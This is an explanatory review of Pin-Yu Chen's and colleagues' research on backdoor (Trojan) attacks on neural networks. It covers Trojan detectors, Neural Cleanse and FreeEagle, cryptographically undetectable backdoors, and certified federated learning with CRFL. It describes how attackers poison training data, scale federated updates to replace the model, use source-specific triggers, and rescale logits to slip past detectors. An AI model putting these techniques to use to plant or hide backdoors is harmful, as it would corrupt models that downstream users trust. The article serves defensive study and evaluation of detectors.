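# Pin-Yu Chen's research on backdoor and Trojan detection in neural networks

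## Backdoors in neural networks and Chen's part in the research

A neural network gets its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, until the network gives the right answers on a large set of examples. In a backdoor attack, also known as a Trojan attack, someone tampers with that process so that the network works normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose in advance. Attackers can do this because few developers control every step themselves. Many collect training data from strangers, pay a cloud company to do the training, or download a finished model and adapt it.

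Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research has co-written papers on detecting backdoored networks, removing backdoors, and proving that a limited attack cannot change a network's predictions. Chen has also helped design several backdoor attacks.

### A traffic-sign classifier and a small cross

Suppose a developer trains a network to recognise traffic signs from photographs labelled with the name of the sign. An attacker with access to the photographs stamps a small cross in the upper right corner of one in ten and changes the label on each of these to "speed limit". The developer notices nothing and trains the network as usual. The network learns what the various signs look like from the untouched photographs, but it also learns from the altered ones that a cross means "speed limit", whatever else is in the picture. It then classifies a stop sign with a cross on it as a speed limit sign, while still recognising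 stop signs without one.

The cross is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label. The poisoning ratio is the share of training samples the attacker has altered, here 10%. A network with a backdoor is called a Trojan network, and one trained without a backdoor is called a clean network. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs the model assigns to the target label. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines this rate over the whole test set, so images that already belong to the target class count as successes. With ten equally common classes, even a clean network would score about 10%.

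The example follows networks that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, trained in order to try out detectors on them. For traffic signs they used GTSRB, a public collection of photographs of German signs, with a dot, a cross or a triangle as the trigger. Across all their test networks the poisoning ratio ran from 10% to 12%. They write the stamping of an image as

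x̂ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

where x is the original image, δ holds the pixel values of the trigger, and m is a mask that equals 1 where the trigger sits and 0 everywhere else. Pixels under the mask take the trigger's values and the rest stay as they were. A defender knows neither m nor δ, which is why so much of the work on detection consists of searching for them.

At these ratios the attack rarely fails. Even the least successful traffic-sign backdoor sent 99.65% of triggered images to the target label. When Wang and colleagues poisoned less of the training data, the average attack success rate was 82% at a poisoning ratio of 1%, 65% at 0.7% and 30% at 0.5%. An attacker therefore doesn't need to poison 10% of the data. Altering 500 images in a training set of 50,000 would still send most triggered inputs to the target label.

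The trigger can also be an everyday object. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) backdoored a classifier of American traffic signs with triggers such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. They then retrained a backdoored American classifier to read Swedish signs, as a developer might do with a downloaded model. The backdoor survived the retraining, and the new network's accuracy dropped by 25% on average when the trigger was present.

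In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the training inputs but leaves their labels correct, so someone inspecting the training set would not find mislabeled images such as a stop sign labeled "speed limit". Wang and colleagues give the example of pictures that look like deer and are labeled "deer", but whose pixels the attacker has adjusted so that the network's internal representation of them is close to that of planes. Training on these pictures teaches the network to classify planes as deer. This attack stretches the usual definition of a backdoor because ordinary pictures of planes cause the error, without the attacker adding a trigger to them. Other clean-label attacks do use a trigger.

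### Why an accuracy test finds nothing

Gu and colleagues describe a cautious customer who fixes the network's design, sends it to an outside trainer, and accepts the returned weights only if the network reaches a required accuracy on images the trainer has never seen. A malicious trainer therefore wants the network to reach that accuracy but answer differently from an honestly trained one when the trigger is present. These goals hardly conflict, because the customer's test images don't contain the trigger and so can't show how the network responds to it.

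Among Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign networks, the least accurate Trojan network scored 92.99% on ordinary test images, and the least accurate clean network scored 92.5%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the least accurate Trojan network scored 90.51% and the least accurate clean one 92.64%. Someone who has both kinds of network can see that two-point gap, but a customer who has only the Trojan network has nothing to compare its score with.

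A bigger test set would not help much. If one test photograph in a thousand contained the cross, the backdoor could lower the measured accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The problem is worse if the developer sets aside part of the poisoned collection for testing, because the photographs with crosses in that part also have the false label, so the test counts the backdoor's output as correct.

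The customer also cannot find the backdoor simply by reading the weights. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker would ideally add a second network that only detects the trigger, but that a customer who had specified the network's design would notice it. Poisoned training avoids this by building the trigger detector into the same weights that recognise the signs.

### Adversarial examples and ordinary poisoning

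Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered after training to fool an untampered model. An attacker making an adversarial example has to compute a change that works on the existing network, whereas an attacker planting a backdoor first chooses a pattern, perhaps an inconspicuous one, and then trains the network to respond to it.

Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as bugs in models that nobody has tampered with, and they expect backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs are fixed. They reason that a neural network is meant to recognise some property of an input and treat inputs with that property differently. A network can learn to ignore faint, meaningless noise and still give inputs marked with a cross the label that its training data tied to the cross. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it explains why research on adversarial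 examples does not resolve the problem of backdoors.

The distinction between a backdoor and an ordinary weakness is less clear to a defender, because clean networks can also be fooled. A universal perturbation, for example, is a single change that alters a network's predictions for many images, much as a trigger does, but nobody planted it. Finding a pattern that fools a network therefore does not show that the network contains a backdoor. Wang and colleagues base one of their detectors on comparing universal perturbations with per-image perturbations, which are computed for a single image.

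Poisoning can also make a network less accurate. Gu and colleagues cite an attack by Shen and colleagues on training shared among many users, in which poisoning 10% of the data caused the network to misclassify one class with a 99% success rate. The figures are similar to those for the cross, but here the errors occur on ordinary images of that class. A routine accuracy check would expose them, so nobody would use the network.

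### Four questions for a defender

What a defender can learn about a backdoor depends on whether they have the finished model, its training data, or control of the training itself. Defenders face four questions, and Chen has published at least one paper on each.

- Does this model contain a backdoor? Wang and colleagues offer two detectors, one that needs a few clean images and one that needs none.
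- Which training samples are poisoned? PSBD (2025), whose first author is Wei Li, looks for them in the training set.
- Can the defender disable the backdoor? REFINE (2025), led by Yukun Chen, is a recent attempt, and a paper led by Pu Zhao (2020) proposed an earlier repair.
- Can the defender prove that limited poisoning changes no prediction? CRFL (2021), led by Chulin Xie, gives such proofs for federated learning, in which clients keep their data and a server combines the model updates they send.

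A defense that handles one part of the backdoor problem rarely handles the others. Abbasi and colleagues describe attackers who edit the weights of a finished model or flip single bits of it in a device's memory. Searching the training data would find nothing in those cases, because no sample was poisoned. Detecting a backdoor does not remove it, and the people who depend on the model may have no clean replacement. A proof that a defense works holds only for attacks up to a stated size and under stated assumptions.

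### Chen, the co-authors and the case for inspection

Chen is a principal research scientist at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York, according to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's profile *Pin-Yu Chen*, and received a doctorate from the University of Michigan in 2016. Chen and Cho-Jui Hsieh wrote the book *Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning* (2022). Backdoors are one topic in Chen's long publication list, which begins with papers on how malware spreads through networks.

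Other researchers led the two central papers on backdoors. Ren Wang, then at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, is the first author of the 2020 paper on detectors, and Chen is the fourth of six. Chulin Xie is the first author of CRFL, and Chen is the third of four. A year earlier, Xie, Chen and two others had published DBA, a backdoor attack on federated learning.

Chen's own views are clearest in *AI Maintenance* (Chen and Das, 2023), an article for the magazine *IEEE Computer*. Chen and Das ask why AI models should go without the regular inspections that cars get. As evidence that industry is unprepared, they cite a survey in which 25 of 28 organisations did not know how to secure their machine-learning systems, and a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 30% of cyberattacks by 2022 would involve data poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. Chen had used both figures in *Holistic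 Adversarial Robustness of AI Models* (2021), a talk at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST. Chen and Das do not say whether the forecast came true, although its date had passed by 2023. The survey is better evidence, though its sample is small.

Chen and Das propose a procedure called the AI model inspector. It starts with questions to the model's operator about what data went into training, how the model is deployed and which risks matter most. The inspector next tests the model on representative data, then actively probes it by generating new inputs to look for failures. If it finds a problem, it repairs the model, repeats the checks and returns the model. Inspections continue for as long as the model is in use because a repaired model can break again. Chen (2022) had described a similar automated pipeline, running from data collection to deployment, a year earlier in a set of slides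 titled *AI Model Inspector*.

Backdoors are one of the article's two worked examples. The inspector runs the detector of Wang and colleagues, using as few as one clean image per class, and then removes any backdoor by fine-tuning the weights with the method from Zhao's paper. Chen and Das also rank models on six levels of robustness, based on the levels of driving automation. Level 0 is standard training with no protection, level 2 is robustness against a single risk in the worst case, and level 4 is robustness against all known risks. A fixed test set can probably establish level 1, which covers natural shifts in the data. From level 2 upwards, they argue, someone has to probe the model actively. This follows from the stop sign example, since no fixed set of ordinary photographs would reveal that the cross triggers a backdoor.

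The case for inspecting models is strong, but the article does not show that the inspection works. Chen and Das report no trial of the whole procedure, no error rates and no costs. Both tools in their backdoor example come from papers that Chen co-wrote. The comparison with cars is also weak in one respect, because an attacker can study a published detector and train a model to evade it, whereas brake pads do not wear in a way designed to pass inspection. Rerunning the same checks after a repair is similarly risky, because the repair may have removed only what those checks can detect.

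Chen has since extended the warning from classifiers to diffusion models, which generate images by turning noise into a picture step by step. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) planted backdoors in these models in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*. In VentureBeat's *Diffusion models can be contaminated with backdoors, study finds*, Chen said that earlier research on backdoors had dealt mainly with classification. IBM Research's *AI diffusion models can be tricked into generating manipulated images* describes an attacker who downloads a sound model from a reputable source, tunes a backdoor into it and posts the result on another site for others to download. "Attackers have no need to access the model's training data," Chen said. Someone who downloads the altered model may have only its weights to examine.

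Researchers were still developing this kind of inspection for language models in early 2026. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presented research on models whose weights anyone can download, and described it as groundwork for a practical scanner.

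## Detecting a Trojan network from a few images or none

Wang and colleagues designed two detectors, one for a defender with a few clean images and one for a defender with none. Both rely on a side effect that a trigger should have on the network.

### The shortcut argument

If adding a small cross to any picture makes a network label it "speed limit", the network must contain some route from the cross to that label that overrides the rest of the picture. Wang and colleagues call this route a shortcut. A defender can compute one small change that moves many images towards "speed limit", and a separate small change for each image that moves only that image. In a Trojan network, both kinds of change should activate the same neurons, because using the shortcut requires the smallest change in either case. A clean network, on this argument, has no shortcut, so the smallest change that turns one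 particular stop sign into a speed limit sign should have little in common with a change that works on every image.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, found something like a shortcut by another method. They recorded how each neuron responded to a set of inputs, treated neurons whose responses rose and fell together as linked, and compared the resulting maps. Unlike clean networks, Trojan networks had prominent loops connecting neurons near the input to neurons near the output. This comparison used the triggered images, which a defender would not have. Their proof that the maps can differ covers only a toy network with two hidden layers of four neurons. The comparison is still separate evidence that an ordinary trigger changes a network's internal structure.

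### Comparing two kinds of perturbation

The data-limited detector needs at least one clean image per class, and it treats each label k in turn as a suspect. A perturbed image x̂ has the same form as a stamped one, but now the defender searches for the mask m, which marks where the patch sits, and for its pixel values δ. Write f_t(x) for the network's logit for class t, meaning its raw output score. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. The universal perturbation for label k solves

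minimise over m, δ: ℓ(images outside k) + ℓ̄(images in k) + λ‖m‖₁

Each image outside k, with predicted label y, contributes this term to ℓ:

max{ f_y(x̂) − max over t ≠ y of f_t(x̂), −τ }

The term is positive while the network predicts the original class and negative once another class overtakes it. The floor of −τ removes any benefit from pushing an image further after its label has clearly changed. In ℓ̄ the two logits swap places, which penalises any change to the label of images already in k. The last part sums the entries of the mask, so a larger λ favours a smaller patch. The search looks for a patch that changes every label except k, as a trigger for k would, but it doesn't explicitly direct images to k.

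For the per-image perturbation, k is the explicit destination. For each image x_i outside k, the defender solves

minimise over m, δ: max{ max over t ≠ k of f_t(x̂_i) − f_k(x̂_i), −τ } + λ‖m‖₁

The defender then applies both perturbations to x_i and reads off the responses r of the penultimate layer, the last one before the network computes its class scores. The similarity for that image is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of responses:

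v_i = cos( r(x_i with the universal patch), r(x_i with its own patch) )

A similarity of 1 means the network responds in the same pattern, whatever the strength of the response, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated. Two patches that look different can therefore match if they have the same effect on the network. Each label's class score is a percentile of its similarities, for example the median. If any class score reaches a threshold T₁, the detector reports a Trojan network and names that class as the target label. In the Trojan network that Wang and colleagues plot, similarities for the target label cluster near 1, while those for other labels scatter around 0.

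With ten classes and five images of each, this method requires 460 searches, because each label needs one universal perturbation and 45 per-image ones.

Wang and colleagues also give a rule that sets the cutoff from the class scores. Each score's distance from the median is divided by a scaled version of the median distance. The scaling factor, 1.4826, makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations for normally distributed data. A class with a result above 2 counts as a target label. Suppose a network's five classes score 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.95 and 0.05. The median is 0.15, and the distances from it are 0.05, 0.05, 0, 0.80 and 0.10. The median distance is 0.05, which becomes 0.074 after scaling. The fourth class gets 0.80 / 0.074 = 10.8 and is flagged as a target label, while the fifth class, the next most extreme, gets only 1.3.

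### Starting from noise

The data-free detector can start from an image of random noise. It looks for a small patch that makes the penultimate layer respond as strongly as possible:

maximise over m, δ, w: Σ w_i r_i(x̂) − λ‖m‖₁

Here r_i is the response of neuron i, and the weights w_i are at least zero and add up to 1. Earlier work had found that a few neurons in Trojan networks respond unusually strongly, and the weights let the search concentrate on those neurons without the defender having to pick them. For any fixed image, the best choice is to put all the weight on the most active neuron, so the search in effect looks for the neuron that a small patch can activate most strongly.

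The defender repeats this from many starting images and averages how much each class's logit rises from the original image to the altered one. If the average rise for some class reaches a threshold T₂, the detector reports a backdoor with that target label. In the paper's example, the target label's logit rose by at least 600 on every one of ten images, while no logit in a clean network rose by more than 10. The patches recovered from Trojan networks often showed the trigger's shape, though sometimes in another colour or position, while those from clean networks looked like noise.

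### Results on the team's own networks

To test the data-limited detector, Wang and colleagues trained 85 Trojan and 85 clean networks, using three architectures and three image datasets. They gave the detector five images per class, or two for traffic signs. At T₁ = 0.7, it correctly classified 82 of the Trojan networks and 84 of the clean ones.

They compared the data-limited detector with Neural Cleanse, a 2019 detector whose first author is Bolun Wang. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes a network assign that label to clean images, and it flags a label whose patch is much smaller than the others. It correctly classified 48 Trojan and 54 clean networks. It did worst on ImageNet, where the trigger was a watermark rather than a small stamp, and caught only 4 of 15 Trojan networks, while the data-limited detector caught 14. Neural Cleanse's poor result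 there fits the theory, since a rule based on patch size should work poorly on large triggers.

However, the margin over Neural Cleanse may be partly due to how the team ran it. On CIFAR-10, where the triggers were small, their run of Neural Cleanse detected 26 of 40 Trojan networks and wrongly flagged 18 of 40 clean ones. In *FreeEagle*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave Neural Cleanse the full training set, and it caught 90% of CIFAR-10 networks with patch triggers, with no false alarms.

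With the automatic outlier rule in place of the fixed threshold, the data-limited detector correctly classified fewer networks, 74 Trojan and 67 clean. Its AUC was still about 1 across the whole collection. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random Trojan network above a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. An AUC near 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups almost perfectly, but someone with a single downloaded model doesn't know what that threshold is. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.96 with one image per class, 0.98 with two and 1 with five.

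There is less evidence for the data-free detector. Its AUC of 0.99 comes from 10 Trojan and 10 clean networks, which make 100 pairs, so a single pair ranked in the wrong order would produce that figure. Even a detector with no false alarms on ten clean networks could have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

Both detectors do worse on the weaker backdoors that Wang and colleagues made by poisoning less of the data:

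| Attack success rate | AUC, data-limited | AUC, data-free |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 82% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 65% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.82 | 0.70 |

A trigger that works 30% of the time could still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly, but it presumably leaves a weaker shortcut. For clean-label attacks, Wang and colleagues report results only for the data-free detector, which reached an AUC of 0.92 on 20 Trojan and 20 clean networks.

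### When few models have backdoors

Half of the networks in these experiments had backdoors. The share on a site that hosts downloadable models is hopefully far smaller. Suppose such a site checks 1,000 models, 10 of them Trojan networks, and the detector's error rates stay the same as in the experiment. The automatic rule would catch about 9 of the 10 and raise about 210 false alarms, so only one alarm in 24 would be real. The fixed threshold of 0.7 would catch about 10 and raise about 12 false alarms, which is usable if someone can examine the 22 flagged models more closely.

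The figure of 12 is an extrapolation from one mistake on 85 clean networks. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, which would mean about 60 false alarms. Wang and colleagues did test the detectors on a set of 55 networks that included 5 Trojan ones, and both kept an AUC of 0.99. But AUC doesn't depend on how rare Trojan networks are, and one in eleven is still a high proportion. The area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on their rarity, was 0.97 for the data-limited detector and 0.96 for the data-free one.

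The result then depends on the threshold, T₁. Wang and colleagues report that any T₁ from 0.54 to 0.896 detects more than 76.5% of Trojan networks and correctly clears more than 82% of clean ones. An 18% false-alarm rate would mean about 178 false alarms among the 990 clean models. They do not describe choosing 0.7 on one set of networks and testing it on another, so the results at 0.7 are probably somewhat better than they would be on new networks.

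The automatic rule avoids choosing T₁ by hand, but its cutoff of 2 is too low. Wang and colleagues describe this cutoff as giving 95% confidence. That would hold for one class, but a ten-class network has ten chances to exceed the cutoff. If class scores were independent and normally distributed, more than a third of clean ten-class networks would be falsely flagged. The measured rate on CIFAR-10 was 20%, which is lower but still high. A higher cutoff would reduce false alarms but miss more backdoors.

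Another problem is that the data-free threshold is in units of logits. Dividing all the weights and biases in a network's final layer by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged, since the same class still has the highest logit, but it would shrink a jump of 600 to 6, below the highest value in the paper's clean example. An attacker could do this in one line of code. A defender could rescale the logits before comparing them, but then T₂ would need a new value. The cosine similarity in the data-limited detector doesn't have this weakness.

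A more reliable way to set a threshold is to train clean networks of the same architecture on similar data and see how they score. But measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% this way would take hundreds of networks, and the intended users of these detectors lack the data to train even one. A large model-sharing site could instead rank many models of the same architecture and examine the highest scorers, without setting a threshold first.

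### Triggers that don't fit the argument

The shortcut argument relies on the trigger working on any image, but an attacker can restrict it to one source class. In the method Fu and colleagues describe, the attacker stamps the trigger on stop signs and relabels them "speed limit", then stamps it on other signs without changing their labels. The network learns to ignore the trigger except on stop signs.

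The data-limited detector should have trouble with a source-specific trigger, such as one that works only on stop signs. With 43 kinds of traffic sign and two images of each, the target label gets 84 similarity scores, and only two come from stop signs, too few to noticeably change the median or the 75th percentile. Fu and colleagues tested only the data-free detector. On ImageNet photographs, its detection rate fell from 76% for patches that worked on every class to 18% for patches that worked on one. One explanation they give is that a source-specific trigger has to outweigh the features of only one class, so it need not activate its neurons as strongly. This seems more likely than another they give, that the detector relies on perturbations that work on any image. Neural Cleanse does rely on these, but the data-free detector computes a new perturbation for each starting image.

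Searching for a fixed trigger can still expose some networks whose triggers vary from one input to the next. The LIRA attack uses a generator to compute a different faint noise pattern for each image. *DeBackdoor* (2025) presents a detector that searches for triggers by trial and error, without using the weights, and found that networks trained with LIRA also learn fixed triggers. On traffic signs, the best fixed noise pattern had an average success rate of 93% in LIRA networks and 10% in clean ones. For WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, the detector had to search for warping patterns specifically. A small masked patch may imitate such a trigger poorly.

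The claim that clean networks have no shortcuts is the weakest part of the argument. In *DeBackdoor*'s experiments on handwritten digits, large patches could "backdoor" even clean networks, because a 10 × 10 patch in the middle of a 28 × 28 image can redraw the digit. The search tended toward the digit 8, which is easy to make out of other digits, and AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.9. Clean networks trained on other image collections were also biased toward one class. If one patch can draw an 8 over any digit, and the best patch for each image also draws an 8, the shared patch and the per-image patches should produce similar neuron responses. The data-limited detector might then report a backdoor in a clean network.

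### Tests by other teams

Fu and colleagues ran the data-free detector with its official code and default settings on thousands of networks, covering five types of trigger. For every method, they set the threshold on 30% of the networks, allowing at most 5% false alarms, and measured performance on the rest. The data-free detector caught 11% of the Trojan networks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, barely better than flagging networks at random.

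Their own detector, FreeEagle, also needs no images. It splits the network in two and analyzes the later layers. For each class, it computes artificial internal responses that those layers assign to that class with high confidence, then checks which other classes also receive some probability. If the same class is repeatedly the runner-up, it is probably the target label. FreeEagle caught 65% of the Trojan networks at a false-alarm rate of 4%.

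The data-free detector caught 76% of ResNet-50 networks, 23% of GoogLeNets and none of the VGG-16 networks when the trigger was a patch that worked on every class. Fu and colleagues suspect that the detector needs deep networks, but each design was paired with a different image collection, so the images could also explain the difference. The recovered triggers that Wang and colleagues display came from ResNet-50s, which may help explain the gap between the two papers' results.

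Results in more recent tests are no better. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven existing detectors on 1,200 Trojan and 210 clean networks. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used 1,350 Trojan and 232 clean networks, and retuned every detector's threshold for each combination of architecture and image collection. Each cell below gives the share of Trojan networks caught, then the false-alarm rate.

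| Test | Data-free detector | Neural Cleanse | FreeEagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 11% / 5% | 28% / 5% | 65% / 4% |
| Yu and colleagues, 1,200 Trojan networks | 22% / 10% | 45% / 14% | 38% / 12% |
| Yu and colleagues, 1,350 Trojan networks | 7% / 9% | 47% / 15% | 35% / 12.5% |

The two 2026 papers share a lead author and much of their test collection, so they count as one confirmation rather than two. Some of their numbers also call for caution. Both give Neural Cleanse an overall detection rate lower than its rate on any of the four image collections, which is impossible for an average. On the TinyImageNet collection, one paper reports a 27% detection rate for the data-free detector and the other reports less than 1%, with the same number of networks and the same false-alarm rate. Both papers also seem to count a detection only when the detector names the right target label,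 which is stricter than requiring it to flag the network as Trojaned.

Even so, two separate groups found that the data-free detector misses most backdoors, and the AUC of 0.99 does not hold for a wider range of networks. If 10 of 1,000 models had Trojans, the detector would catch one and raise about 50 false alarms at the rates Fu and colleagues reported. Neither group tested the data-limited detector, so its much stronger results from 2020 still lack an independent check.

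Both teams were promoting their own detectors, which outsiders have not yet tested in the same way. FreeEagle's detection rate fell from 65% to below 40% when Yu and colleagues tested it. Their first detector examines only the weights of the final layer, takes about a millisecond, and caught 97% of Trojan networks with 1% false alarms. On a larger set with 382 clean networks, false alarms rose to 4%. They had configured it using 864 Trojan and 160 clean networks from the same architectures and image collections, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar model would not have.

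### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that better detectors will not help in some settings if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. Their attacker keeps a secret key and can use it to change the classifier's answer by slightly altering any input. The alteration depends on the input, so there need not be a fixed patch to recover.

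One of their results applies to any classifier, but only when the defender is limited to submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. If digital signatures are hard to forge, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. The result doesn't rule out Wang and colleagues' detectors, which use the model's weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result that holds even if the defender has the weights and the training data. It applies to two simple kinds of model, those built on random Fourier features (randomly chosen wave functions of the input) and random networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The defender would have to solve a problem that computer scientists believe is intractable to distinguish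 the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The problem involves lattices for the Fourier models and hidden cliques in random graphs for the networks.

The stronger proof does not extend to the deep image classifiers in these experiments. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably fail their standard, because existing statistical tests can detect such tampering. Detectors can therefore be worth running against ordinary attacks, but passing one cannot prove that a model from an untrusted trainer is free of backdoors.

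Goldwasser and colleagues suggest looking for ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. A customer could demand proof that the trainer ran the agreed procedure with genuinely random numbers, or could add random noise to every input before classifying it. The noise works only if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are. Further training is less promising, since they show that backdoors built from digital signatures can survive it.

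## Certifying federated learning against backdoors

In federated learning, the training data stay with clients such as phones or hospitals, so the server cannot search the data for stamped images. But the server chooses how to combine the clients' updates, and Pin-Yu Chen and co-authors have used that control to prove that certain attacks cannot change a model's prediction.

### A federated round and how attackers exploit it

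Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, describe a round of training in three steps. The server sends its current weights to the clients. Each client trains on its own data and returns the difference between its new weights and the old ones. The server then adds an average of these differences to its model:

w_new = w_old + Σ s_i · Δ_i

Here Δ_i is the update from client i, and s_i is that client's share of the average, which usually depends on how much data the client has.

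With 20 equal clients, each update counts for a twentieth. A malicious client can get around this by enlarging its update before sending it. Multiplying the update by 20 has the same effect as all 20 clients sending the original. Researchers call this model replacement, because the attacker's model can largely replace the one the honest clients were building. In an example from Cao and colleagues, malicious clients relabel cars with certain stripes as birds and scale up their updates, and the shared model then classifies striped cars as birds.

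Malicious clients can also work together. Xie, Huang, Chen and Li presented a distributed backdoor attack, DBA, at ICLR in 2020. The attackers split a trigger into parts, and each client plants one. The defense that Xie and Chen published a year later assumes this kind of coordination, with all the attackers acting in the same round.

### How CRFL works

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, add two operations to each round and a vote at the end:

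1. The server combines the clients' updates as usual.
2. It clips the weights. If the weight vector is longer than a limit ρ, the server shrinks all the weights by the same factor until the length is ρ.
3. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and starts the next round from the noisy model.
4. After the last round it clips the model once more. To classify an input, it makes 1,000 copies of the model, adds fresh noise to each, and takes the class with the most votes. This is parameter smoothing.

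The certificate applies to one test input at a time, with or without the trigger. It guarantees that the vote picks the same class as it would have if the malicious clients had trained on unaltered data. Unlike the detectors of Wang and colleagues, CRFL doesn't detect whether a backdoor exists. The guaranteed class may also be wrong. If the cleanly trained model mistakes a 4 for a 9, the certificate guarantees that the poisoned model does too.

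The clean model in this comparison is hypothetical. In the proof, the same clients still enlarge their updates by the same factor but compute them from clean data, so the guarantee does not cover harm from the enlargement itself.

### Why close models vote alike

The first step of the proof bounds how far apart the poisoned and clean models can be. Both start the attack round from the same weights. With a convex (bowl-shaped) loss and a small enough learning rate, training two models on the same sample never drives them further apart. Only the altered samples create a gap, which is at most proportional to the size of the trigger. The proportion depends on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the gradient (which sets the direction and size of a training step) can change for a given change in the input.

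The server then adds noise, so each model becomes a probability distribution over possible models. The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the difference between the two distributions. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, this is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². Later clean rounds treat both models in the same way, so they cannot increase the divergence.

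The second step shows that similar clouds produce the same vote. Let p_A be a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's share. The winner stays the same if the divergence is below −ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²). Putting the two steps together gives the certified radius, the size below which a trigger provably cannot change the prediction:

radius² = −ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²) · σ² / (2 · R · L² · Σ a_i² · Π(2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1))

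R is the number of attackers, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The sum runs over the attackers and the product over the rounds after the attack. For each attacker, a_i is the product of five numbers: its share of the average, the factor by which it enlarges its update, its number of local training steps, its learning rate, and the fraction of each training batch that it poisons.

### A radius for one handwritten digit

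Xie and colleagues tested CRFL on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The following figures are calculated from their formula and MNIST settings, assuming each of the 20 clients has a share of 1/20.

Suppose 759 of the 1,000 noisy copies vote for the winning class and 41 for the runner-up. Allowing 0.059 for sampling error gives p_A = 0.70 and p_B = 0.10, so the logarithmic term is 0.316. The clipping limit is 3 and σ is 0.01. For this limit, the Lipschitz constant is √(2 + 2·3 + 3²) = √17. The last four numbers in a_i multiply to 0.015, and dividing by 20 gives 0.00075. With one attacker,

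radius = √(0.316 · 0.01² / (2 · 17 · 0.00075²)) ≈ 1.29

With two attackers, both R and the sum double, which halves the radius to about 0.64.

The size of a trigger is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Even when the vote is unanimous, the certificate covers only triggers up to about size 1.99. If pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a four-pixel white square on a black background has size 2, so the certificate doesn't cover it. Many triggers in the backdoor literature are larger than that square. The triggers in the experiments had size 0.1. Spread evenly over four pixels, a trigger of that size changes each by 0.05, which would be hard to see.

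More noise would increase the radius if the votes stayed the same, but it also makes the copies disagree more. The noise is already considerable. A logistic regression model for MNIST has 7,850 weights, so noise of 0.01 on each has a total length of about 0.9, while the weights themselves are limited to a length of 3. For a network with 11 million weights, the same noise on each would have a total length of about 33.

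### What the proof assumes

The convexity assumption excludes almost all modern neural networks. Xie and colleagues used logistic regression, which satisfies the assumption, on MNIST, the larger EMNIST collection of handwritten characters, and loan data. In a deep network, a small difference between two models can grow with further training, so the bound on that difference fails. CRFL can still run on such a network, but the formula no longer provides a guarantee.

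The treatment of labels is a more basic problem because it also affects logistic regression. An ordinary backdoor attack changes both the image and its label, but the lemma that gives √17 assumes that the label stays the same. In logistic regression, changing only an image's label shifts its gradient by √2 times the length of the image. That shift is 10 for a digit drawn with 50 white pixels, while the calculation above allows only 0.41 for a trigger of size 0.1. The proof of the 1.29 radius therefore covers clean-label attacks, in which poisoned images have correct labels, but not ordinary backdoor attacks.

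The formula also requires the number of attackers, how much they enlarge their updates, and how much data they poison. Doubling the enlargement halves the radius. A real server would have to guess upper limits for all three inputs, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who exceeds them.

The proof covers attackers who all attack in the same round. Xie and colleagues suggest handling repeated attacks by applying the analysis to each attack period. This seems feasible, but the divergences from separate rounds add up, so the radius shrinks with the square root of the number of attacks. After 100 identical attack rounds, a radius of 1.29 would shrink to about 0.13.

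In principle, clean rounds after the attack offset some of this, because each multiplies the denominator by 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1, and a factor below 1 enlarges the radius. But here ρ/σ is 300, so the factor equals 1 to more than 19,000 decimal places. For a round to remove even a third of the divergence, σ would have to be about as large as ρ, which would mean adding noise with a standard deviation of about 3 to every weight of a model whose entire weight vector has length at most 3.

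A better way to enlarge the radius is to reduce the attackers' share of the average. Xie and colleagues found that CRFL certified more when the server replaced the ordinary average with RFA, a robust aggregation rule that gives outlying updates less weight. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) also reports an improvement from RFA, in a test with 10 clients, 4 of them malicious. CRFL's certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are correctly classified and certified, was 67.5% with the ordinary average and 70.3% with RFA. The paper's own method reached 73.1%. Some of the radii it lists are negative, which is impossible for the size of a trigger, so its certificates are not directly comparable with Xie and colleagues' certificates.

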